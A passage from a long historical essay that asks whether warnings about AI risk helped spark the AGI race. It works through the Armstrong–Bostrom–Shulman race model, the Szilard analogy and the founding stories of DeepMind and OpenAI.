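Bostrom explained in 2011 how such a fear can backfire on a country that is already ahead. Its discoveries leak, through spies or because others see what works, and may leak faster as its lead grows. If the leader hurries, both sides get more destructive weapons and its lead grows little. He suggested that a leader might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead, and that rushing to build a fission bomb long before any enemy could might be counterproductive.

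Talk of an AI race can do harm before any race begins. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and a real race, including an incentive to cut corners. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the narrative of an AI arms race among states rested on a mistaken view of the dangers and created new ones.

### Money and staff

A safety mission can bring in people and money that an ordinary technology company couldn't get. A donor who wants to prevent extinction may fund a laboratory that no investor would. A researcher who thinks AGI is dangerous may be willing to work only for a company that takes the danger seriously. A commenter on *Richard Ngo's Shortform* suggested that the safety community could speed up the race this way, by drawing talent into work that makes AI more capable.

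We should count only the people and money that the warning added to AGI development. A researcher who would otherwise have stayed in physics adds to the effort, while one who leaves Google for a more cautious company only moves within it. We would therefore want to know which offers people turned down, whether they took lower pay for the mission, and whether they left when they thought the company had abandoned it. We would also want to know whether a commercial investor would otherwise have put in the same amount of money.

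### Permission

Some people thought AGI too dangerous to build merely for profit or glory. The idea that it must be made safe can overcome their reluctance. They reason that making powerful systems safe requires studying them, which requires building them, so the danger that had kept them away becomes their reason to start. In *What just happened?*, Ngo makes largely this complaint about safety arguments at the AI companies.

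Permission is the hardest of the five mechanisms to prove, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a safety argument persuaded people to go ahead or gave them an excuse for what they already wanted to do. The best evidence would be a case where people were ready to hold back until a safety argument changed their minds. It would also help to know whether they then did the safety work that had justified going ahead, and whether they had ever named a result that would make them stop. Permission is the mechanism closest to the remedy claim, since it works best on people who think a well-built AGI would do more than avoid disaster.

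### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written two years before OpenAI was founded, analyzes mathematically how much AI builders' beliefs about each other matter once there are several of them.

Each team in the model has some capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

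A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI works. If *e* is 1, the team sees a rival's safe and successful AI as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader has chosen safety *s*, what should the follower do?

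1. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by cutting its precautions to just below *s* − *d*. Its AI then works with roughly that probability, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *d*.
2. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which the follower values at 1 − *e*. Staying behind is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*).
3. Overtaking pays if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

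The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *d*/*e* without being overtaken by the follower. A lower level would add risk without any benefit. When *d*/*e* is greater than 1, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and cap, writing Δ for the lead.

With a lead of 0.2, the result depends heavily on enmity:

| Enmity, *e* | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
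|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the leader's safety is 0.5. Staying behind is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the follower, and overtaking is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader became more careful and chose 0.6, overtaking would be worth 0.4 and staying behind only 0.36, so the follower would overtake. The teams are equally skilled in all three rows.

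The belief that nobody else can be trusted with AGI raises *e*. If a founder expects a rival to use a working AGI to impose that rival's values on everybody, 1 − *e* is close to zero. Doubts about a rival's competence have the same effect. If the follower would be happy for anyone to succeed but thinks the leader's precautions are only half as good as they look, staying behind is worth *s*/2, as if *e* were 0.5.

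Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same level of enmity, but their derivation shows that the follower's enmity limits how many precautions the leader can take. So the model supports Hoffman's complaint about OpenAI: a company that enters late because it distrusts the front-runner forces the front-runner to drop precautions, even if both companies mean well.

The remedy claim on its own should slow the race. Someone who believed that any well-built AGI would protect all of humanity would be glad to see a rival build one, and would have an *e* near zero. The claim speeds up the race when people also believe that they can't rely on anyone else to build AGI well or use it well.

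### More teams and more information

For the general case, the paper draws each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum, μ. A large μ means that skill counts for much more than skipping precautions. Greater μ always lowers the risk, and so does lower enmity. The authors then compared three states of knowledge. For μ = 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

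| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk then falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

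The effect of information surprised the authors. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's strength, including its own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so do two teams that learn they are nearly even. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own strength. With two teams and both μ (the importance of skill) and *e* (enmity) at 0.2, the risk of disaster is 67 percent if the teams know everything and 89 percent if each knows only its own strength.

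Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is less true now that companies publish their scores on the same tests. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, agreeing on common aims, and encouraging teams to merge, but they admitted that secrecy, which often reduces risk in their model, makes trust harder to build.

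The model can show what follows if an idea adds a team or makes the teams trust each other less. It can't show that an idea created the race, because the number of teams, their enmity and their wish to win are all inputs.

The model also gives nobody the option of staying out. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) consider that option for states deciding whether to race to superintelligence. They argue that superintelligence is so dangerous, even to the winner, that the race is a trust dilemma. It is more often described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back while the other races 0. Each side then does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one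 results depends on what each side expects of the other. Roussel (2026) similarly argues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

### Szilard and the bomb

Physicists faced a choice of this sort in 1939, and Leo Szilard tried both options. Szilard, a Hungarian, fled Germany in 1933 and soon afterwards had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He patented it in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, treats this as an attempt to control a dangerous idea. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian thinks Szilard was trying to interest the authorities in it. MIRI later commissioned a study of Szilard for its lessons about AI. MIRI's summary of the study, *New report* (2015), leaves his purpose open and says the patent achieved neither aim.

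In January 1939 Szilard learned that German chemists had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, the chain reaction might make a bomb possible. He asked physicists outside the dictatorships to share such results only privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at perhaps 10 percent, but he agreed to hold his paper back when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him.

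The plan came close to working. Leading British physicists and other American laboratories supported it, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. According to Weart, Joliot believed in open science, but he and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken American press release had also led them to think the secret was already out. In a trust dilemma, restraint fails because of doubts like these about what others will do.

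In April Joliot's group published its estimate of the number of neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. Szilard's campaign may even have added to the problem. Wellerstein told Grace that although the campaign failed, it "primed" other physicists to think about weapons, an attention hazard of the kind Bostrom described.

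Secrecy worked better a year later. In 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons for a reactor to use it to slow neutrons down, and Columbia kept his measurement secret. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

By then Szilard had switched to urging a programme of his own. In the summer of 1939 he began to worry that Germany would get uranium from the Belgian Congo, and he drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed to President Roosevelt on 2 August. *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, gives the usual account that the letter led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein doubts that it changed the timing. It produced a small committee, and by about 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably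 too difficult to build during the war. A British report that year changed their minds, with the help of the science administrator Vannevar Bush. MIRI likewise found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration. So the most famous alarm said to have started a weapons programme may not have done so, and a warning about AGI that came before an AGI company may not have caused its founding either.

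The comparison with AI holds best for motives. Szilard feared the weapon but helped to build it because he feared a German one more. Germany turned out to be far behind, and Bostrom calls the fear of a German bomb unfounded but reasonable on the evidence people had at the start. He cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who thought he had been right to join the project but should have reconsidered once it was clear that Germany had no bomb and would lose anyway. Eugene Wigner, who helped Szilard approach Einstein, also saw the bomb as a possible remedy for war. He recalled hoping that atomic weapons would end war by forcing nations to accept a common authority, and said this hope was almost as strong a motive as the fear.

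The comparison with the atomic bomb holds less well for the technology. Having a bomb before Hitler was a real protection because its owner could control it, but a badly aligned AGI would be as dangerous to its builder as to anyone else. The fear was also different, since the rival in 1939 was a murderous state about to start a world war, while OpenAI's rival was a search company.

henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, suggests that people worried about AI should have begun with Szilard's first plan, secrecy, instead of going straight to his second. He admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The first plan would have been hard to copy in 2000, though. Szilard wanted to hide particular measurements that only a few laboratories could make. The early risk writers had no such figure to hide, and the general idea had been public for decades.

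Szilard also lost control of what he had helped to begin. In 1945 he petitioned against using the bomb on Japan, and he worked on the Franck Report, which asked for a demonstration first. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a panel of scientists that included Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer rejected the report. One lesson people draw from this is not to start a project you can't stop. *Linkpost*, which reviews a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis of how the atomic scientists failed to influence policy, describes an opposite lesson, that you must make decisions yourself to affect them reliably. The reviewer was not fully convinced, but a reader who accepted that lesson and feared AGI would have one more reason to found a company.

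## Did the idea help to start DeepMind?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. No large company was openly racing to build AGI then, so fear of a rival can't explain why they started. Early writers on AI risk might have given the founders a reason to build AGI, introduced them to an investor, or persuaded someone to fund them. The evidence about the introduction and the funding is fairly good, but the founders' reasons are harder to judge, partly because Legg and Hassabis came to AGI by different routes.

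### Legg's route

Legg, a New Zealander, had the closest ties to the early risk writers. Around 2000 he worked at Webmind, Ben Goertzel's company in New York, which was trying to build AGI alongside some commercial products. According to a 2023 TIME profile, he was a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and decided that human-level AI had a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. He took this forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and began a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003.

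Kurzweil is optimistic about intelligent machines. If his book convinced Legg that AGI was coming, Legg did not need a warning to draw his attention to it.

Legg may have met the warnings soon afterwards. Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000, and Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that he came to persuade the company perhaps to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to create AGI himself. Goertzel was writing some 25 years later, in a reply to a book he disliked, and his account of Yudkowsky's warnings is hard to reconcile with *The Plan to Singularity*, written only a year before the visit, in which Yudkowsky was in a hurry to reach the Singularity. Perhaps Yudkowsky was more cautious in conversation than in print, or perhaps Goertzel is remembering an argument that Yudkowsky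 made later. Goertzel doesn't mention whether Legg was there.

Legg later posted on Yudkowsky's mailing list, SL4. He can't have got his ambition to build AGI there, because Webmind was at work before the list existed, but he could have learned there to worry about AGI. The circle was small. Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2002, unaware that a physicist had used it five years earlier. Goertzel made it the title of a book he edited, which included a chapter by Yudkowsky on how to make such a system safe.

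In his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence*, Legg (2008) studied how an ideal agent would behave in a world it knows nothing about in advance. This theoretical agent sets an upper limit on how well any general-purpose program could perform, and Legg examined what stops real programs from reaching it. He discussed the consequences of superintelligence only at the end. The thesis won him a $10,000 prize from the Canadian counterpart of Yudkowsky's institute.

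But Legg did not accept the institute's strategy. In a 2009 blog post on how to fund safe AGI, he said he understood the institute to believe that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, had any hope of being safe. He called this "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it almost certain to fail. He proposed a parent organisation that would act like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping the ones that made no progress, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

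The post is the best evidence that Legg was thinking about the danger shortly before he helped to start DeepMind. It also shows that he and the institute drew nearly opposite practical conclusions from it. The institute wanted a theory of safety before anyone built the machine, whereas Legg would have paid several teams to start building and dealt with most of the safety problem when one of them got close.

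On 31 October 2009 he gave a talk to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, wrote it up two days later. Legg made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

- Ordinary desktop computers would manage a petaflop, a thousand trillion calculations a second.
- Researchers would have powerful algorithms that could do what deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, do.
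- Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward, a process called reinforcement learning.

Legg concluded that many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and that some would get promising results and gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop machine. Wood took this to mean that an algorithm that was almost human-level on a desktop might suddenly become superintelligent on a supercomputer. Legg added on his last slide that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

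Wood's account of the talk contains the power claim and the danger claim but no promise of rescue. Legg used Yudkowsky's phrase "Friendly AI", which shows how much of the danger claim he took from Yudkowsky. In Legg's scenario, other people build the dangerous machine by combining neural networks with reinforcement learning. A year later Legg was co-running a company that combined the two. He could well have reasoned that if many groups were going to try, a group that understood the danger should be among them, but Wood doesn't report him saying so.

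### A risk he was working on

In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg answered written questions for a series of interviews on LessWrong. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he put the chance at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the period soon after human-level AI, and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

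The interviewer also asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work. He thought any abstract analysis of safety would be very shaky without a "concrete and grounded understanding of AGI". This is close to the permission argument, in which the need for safety becomes a reason to build. One reader objected that researchers could gain that understanding without building AGI, by studying a range of possible designs and checking that they were safe before trying any of them.

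Two of Legg's other answers look odd coming from a founder. Asked what milestone would mean human-level AI was within five years, he said we would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them. DeepMind's first big project was a program that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen, though it learned each game largely from scratch. Legg also thought too few people were aware of the risk, but warned that awareness might lead to some kind of arms race if large companies or governments "start to secretly panic".

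So he had seen how a warning could start a race, but he went on with the work. TIME reports that he also often raised AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers".

Legg feared AGI before DeepMind existed, and he knew the early writers' work well enough to argue with it. The evidence suggests that this fear made him keener to build AGI but doesn't prove it, because he was already working for a company with that aim in 2000.

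### Hassabis's route

Hassabis started even earlier. In 1988, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom were still boys, he wrote a program for his home computer that played the board game Othello. It beat his younger brother, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI*. He was also one of the best chess players of his age in the world, and he wondered whether a computer could learn from experience as he had.

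The journalist Hal Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis, on a trip to Japan in 1997, told a board-game master he would one day build a program to beat the best human player of Go. Hassabis ran a video-game studio, Elixir, from 1998 to 2005, and then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, studying memory and imagination. Charles Matthews, who mentored him as a Go player at Cambridge, remembers that at 20 Hassabis thought certain things had to be in place before he could work on AI at the level he wanted. Matthews believes he started Elixir simply to learn how to manage people. His career may look more planned in hindsight than it was, but the remark about Go predates Yudkowsky's institute by three years, and DeepMind kept the promise in 2016.

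Hassabis gives much the same history. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he said he had probably read too much science fiction as a teenager. He also mentioned *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and machines, and biographies of Alan Turing and Richard Feynman. Physics was his favourite subject at school, but he was interested in more big questions than he could answer in one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool to help scientists answer them. He said he would have worked on AI in any case, "in academia or wherever".

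Hassabis's pitch to investors in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. This somewhat resembles Bostrom's early case for superintelligence, but Bostrom wanted protection against extinction, while the pitch invoked no danger. Hassabis says that by "everything else" he meant advancing science and medicine, including questions such as the nature of time. He once gave the *Observer* newspaper a more practical list that ranged from cancer and climate change to the financial system. A person could want all of this without having heard that AGI might kill anyone.

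He had heard it. Hassabis met Legg in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher. *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind based on long interviews with Hassabis, reports that a lecture that year on the danger of superintelligence brought them together. This may have been the Halloween talk, though Wood doesn't mention Hassabis. If Mallaby is right, the claim that superintelligence is dangerous helped to bring together two of DeepMind's three founders. But they worked at the same university and wanted to build the same thing, so they might easily have met some other way. Hassabis had also wanted to build AI for twenty years, so he could have gone to the lecture because he was interested in superintelligence, not because he was worried about its danger.

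*Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that the best chance of safe AI was a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single body with no superior or equal. Hassabis imagined a group of elite scientists working on safe superintelligence in a secluded research centre. Mallaby traces this vision to the Manhattan Project and to *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a gifted boy trains on a space station to save humanity from aliens.

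Hassabis liked the nuclear comparison. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recalled him pointing out that DeepMind's first office was beside the crossing where Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Mallaby's retelling, Hassabis said the office was perfect because "we are the new Manhattan Project".

This is a recognisable form of the remedy claim, in which one careful group builds AGI first and keeps everyone safe. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) likewise write in the *New York Times* article *Ego, fear and money* that the three founders thought their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. That sentence is the reporters' summary of what the founders believed in 2010, and the quotation they give from Suleyman is milder. He saw no contradiction in building the technology, because the goal was to "mitigate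 the downsides", not to eliminate it or pause its development.

The sources show that Hassabis's wish to build AGI came before the early writing on AI risk. They suggest that he later took an idea of how to go about it from that writing, or from the same science fiction its authors had read. Nobody has produced a letter or diary entry from 2009 or 2010 in which Hassabis says he must build AGI because somebody careless will otherwise.

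### The introduction

The Singularity Summit was the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute, and the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped to pay for it. Speakers there regularly presented AI as both a danger and a remedy. At the 2009 Summit, Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, said that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill us and that a controlled one "could save us".

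Hassabis spoke at the next Summit, in San Francisco in August 2010, about how to build AGI by copying the brain's general methods but not its wiring. Hodson describes him stalling for a moment before he could say "AGI" aloud. His opening slide had the word DeepMind in the corner, which nobody had shown in public before. Hodson says that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that the lecture was an "alibi" because he needed a minute with Thiel.

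Accounts of how he got it differ in detail. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis met Thiel at the Summit and, knowing that Thiel was a strong chess player, talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight instead of his company. Thiel was interested and invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis pitched the company. Metz and colleagues begin with a cocktail party at Thiel's house, which had a chessboard in the living room. They quote Hassabis as saying that he had prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to use chess as his "unique hook".

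Metz and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel. Hodson leaves Yudkowsky out, and so did Mallaby when he told the story to the Council. Altman credited Yudkowsky in a tweet with helping DeepMind get funding, but Altman wasn't there. Still, Metz and colleagues interviewed more than eighty people, and Yudkowsky could have introduced the two men even if they first spoke at his institute's conference.

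It seems safe to say that the institute's network introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and Yudkowsky probably made the introduction himself. How much this mattered is less clear. Hassabis was persistent enough to spend a year preparing for one conversation, and he might have reached Thiel another way. But he would have had trouble finding another conference where a rich investor had come to hear people talk about building minds.

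### The money

DeepMind raised £2 million in its first round, of which £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) came from Thiel and his venture capital firm. Mallaby says they got half the company for this absurdly low price, and that Hassabis accepted because there was "no plan B". Smaller investors put in the other £600,000, so Thiel was not the only one willing to invest. But Hassabis remembers the British venture capitalists being confused by his two-step plan, and the smaller investors might have stayed away without Thiel.

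With only £600,000, DeepMind would probably have closed before its program could win at *Pong*, the simplest of the Atari games. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the program kept losing 21–0 for what felt like six months. The founders were taking no salary, the money was running out, and he began to wonder whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and before long it was winning whole games. Torres's hedged claim about the Summit and DeepMind is therefore reasonable.

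Thiel's reasons for investing give less support to the charge against the warnings. At the 2009 Summit he sat on a panel with Yudkowsky, and The New Atlantis reported him as saying that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". But Hodson reports that in a talk at the same conference, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. An investor with that fear would fund AGI to make it arrive sooner. The LessWrong review of Mallaby's book adds that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else believed in it, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. The claim about AI's power evidently moved him, along with a hope of economic rescue, but there is little sign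 that the danger did.

Jaan Tallinn much more clearly invested because of the warnings. GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, published a conversation in which he said that the Singularity Institute had first brought the problem of Friendly AI to his attention. Tallinn took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, and he has corrected writers who name him alongside Thiel as one of its original backers. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

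Tallinn, the investor whom the warnings most plainly influenced, arrived after DeepMind had started and owned very little of it. Pulse estimated that if Google paid the reported $600 million for the company, Thiel's fund would have received about $164 million, or roughly 27 percent. On the same assumption, Tallinn's holding was worth about $6 million. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* described Thiel's fund as a small investor along with Tallinn and others, but the fund's stake was not small.

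Elon Musk invested in DeepMind because Hassabis frightened him. The two met around 2012 at a conference that Thiel's fund organised, and later had lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the settlers there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk was speechless, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology. In this case, the warning about AGI that brought in money came from the man who was trying to build it.

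The sources show that the institute's circle supplied most of DeepMind's first money, and that the company would have struggled to survive without it. They also show that fear brought in Musk, and strongly suggest that it brought in Tallinn, but both men invested later. They point to Thiel's impatience as the motive for the earliest investment.

The large sums came from outside the circle. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, after Google's co-founder Larry Page had seen the Atari program. Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company. DeepMind's founders still had the danger in mind, and insisted on an independent ethics board and a ban on military uses. But Google could afford research on a scale that Thiel had declined to fund. In 2017 alone DeepMind lost £282 million, about two hundred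 times what Thiel had first invested.

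## Did the idea help to start OpenAI?

Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 gave later founders a rich rival to fear, which Hassabis and Legg hadn't had in 2010. OpenAI's founders discussed that rival in emails they didn't expect strangers to read. The emails became public because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave most of its early money, sued the company in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from the court file and others that OpenAI published in its own defence. They are a much better record than anyone has produced for DeepMind, though both sides had an interest in which emails came out, and redactions hide some of the names.

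### What Musk and Altman had read

Musk already feared AI when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, because Hassabis had alarmed him over lunch about two years earlier. But he recommended the book on Twitter that August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes him calling superintelligence "our greatest existential threat". Before he helped to start OpenAI, he also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to pass on to researchers working on such risks. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so the gift equaled about five years of their combined budgets.

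Altman's reading is easier to trace. He was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, when he published two blog posts early in 2015, which *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reprints. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that such a machine might get rid of us without hating us, as we wash bacteria off our hands, simply to get resources we were using. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject, and thanked people for reading drafts, including Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI and especially Dario Amodei.

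In the second post, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. He wanted companies to show regulators what their systems could do, and suggested that beyond a certain point developers should work only on computers cut off from any network. He hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

Altman also proposed that the first superhuman machine should do no harm to humanity, should detect other such machines under development but take no action against them, and should otherwise have no effect on the world. These rules are almost the opposite of the remedy claim. He granted that a superhuman machine could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but said that this was "not the default case".

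### The email of 25 May 2015

A few months later, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could get many of the top fifty or so researchers. A nonprofit could hold the technology for the world, and the staff could earn start-up money if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

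Altman's email depends on the power claim. If AI were just another product, it would hardly matter whether Google built it first, and nobody would compare it to the Manhattan Project. Altman only implies the danger claim. He asks whether we can stop AI, so he presumably sees some reason to stop it, but he doesn't say that Google's AI might kill everyone or that his own would be safer.

Nothing in Altman's email suggests the remedy claim, that a well-made AI would protect humanity from engineered viruses, nanotechnology or badly made AIs. He relied instead on his belief that somebody would build AI whatever he did, and on his distrust of Google. Bostrom had also argued in 2002 that superintelligence was coming anyway, but people in Silicon Valley could easily pick up that belief without reading him.

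The email's argument is thin. Altman gave no reason for thinking AI was unstoppable. He had just told the public that governments could slow some developers down, which would be worth doing even if nobody could stop them all. He also didn't ask whether a second Manhattan Project would make Google hurry. But he was only trying to start a conversation, and the two men may have discussed all this by phone.

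In the email, Altman still promised to support regulation "aggressively". But in June he suggested holding back a letter calling for regulation until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed. That put the launch ahead of regulation, which we wouldn't expect from someone building AI only because nobody could stop it. Musk told the court in 2026 that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said the meeting was about AI safety.

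### A different kind of remedy

In the same June email, Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it the safest. The mission included a promise of protection, but a different one from that in Bostrom's early papers or Yudkowsky's. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Altman as saying at the launch that he wanted AI for everyone, not "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any ...". Greg Brockman, who ran OpenAI's technical work, told a fact-checker in March 2016 that many agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

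Under Yudkowsky's first-mover argument, a crowd of equals would have no time to form. OpenAI's founders had accepted enough of the early writing to want to be first, but they hoped that being first wouldn't give anybody lasting power. Their plan could work only if AI improved slowly enough for others to catch up, or if the winner willingly gave away its advantage.

### Larry Page and the name "Freemind"

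Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google, in a quarrel, called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on an open-source nonprofit.

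We have only Musk's side of that conversation. He also testified that he came up with the idea for OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. However, the earliest written proposal in the published emails is Altman's, and Musk's reply to it was lukewarm at best. But both men's accounts of how OpenAI started begin with Google.

By November Musk was fully committed. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes an email in which Musk suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind", to contrast with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He was ready to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat", then "action should follow belief".

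This is the most direct evidence that fear of AI helped to start an AGI company. Musk was writing privately, before OpenAI existed, to someone who already agreed with him and didn't need to be won over with a noble motive. But that fear could also have led him to give another $10 million to safety research. He chose to build a competitor because he feared DeepMind.

The legible text of the emails doesn't mention Bostrom or Yudkowsky. A commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives* says that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015, and that the founders had long, reflective discussions. Another commenter, who had read leaked emails from similar situations, thought that people at this level improvise, and that they talk about power by phone to avoid leaving a record. The emails therefore neither support nor contradict Altman's later tweet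 that Yudkowsky played a "critical" part in the decision to start OpenAI.

### What the mission bought

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. Brockman's draft announcement put its funding at $100 million, but Musk insisted on $1 billion so that it wouldn't sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't, and eventually gave $38 million.

The mission helped with hiring. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers", and he told Musk that the recruits were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Brockman wrote in his notes in February 2016 that the founding team's salaries were $275,000, including a $100,000 raise the day after the launch. One team member had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Another researcher, whom Brockman was still trying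 to hire from Google, was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock.

Some very able people accepted much less money to work at OpenAI, but this doesn't show that fear of extinction persuaded them. Musk said the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent, and neither his draft of its opening paragraphs nor Altman's mentions extinction. In these drafts, OpenAI promises to benefit humanity, to spread AI widely and to keep its power from being concentrated in a few hands. The recruits Brockman described had offers from Google, DeepMind or Facebook, or already worked there, so much of OpenAI's early talent was already in AI research.

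### How people worried about AI received it

Six days after OpenAI launched, Scott Alexander published an essay on Slate Star Codex opposing its plan for openness. He compared OpenAI to people who fear a monopoly on nuclear weapons and so send every household instructions for building a cheap bomb. In his analogy, a slight mistake in building the bomb would set it off and destroy half the planet.

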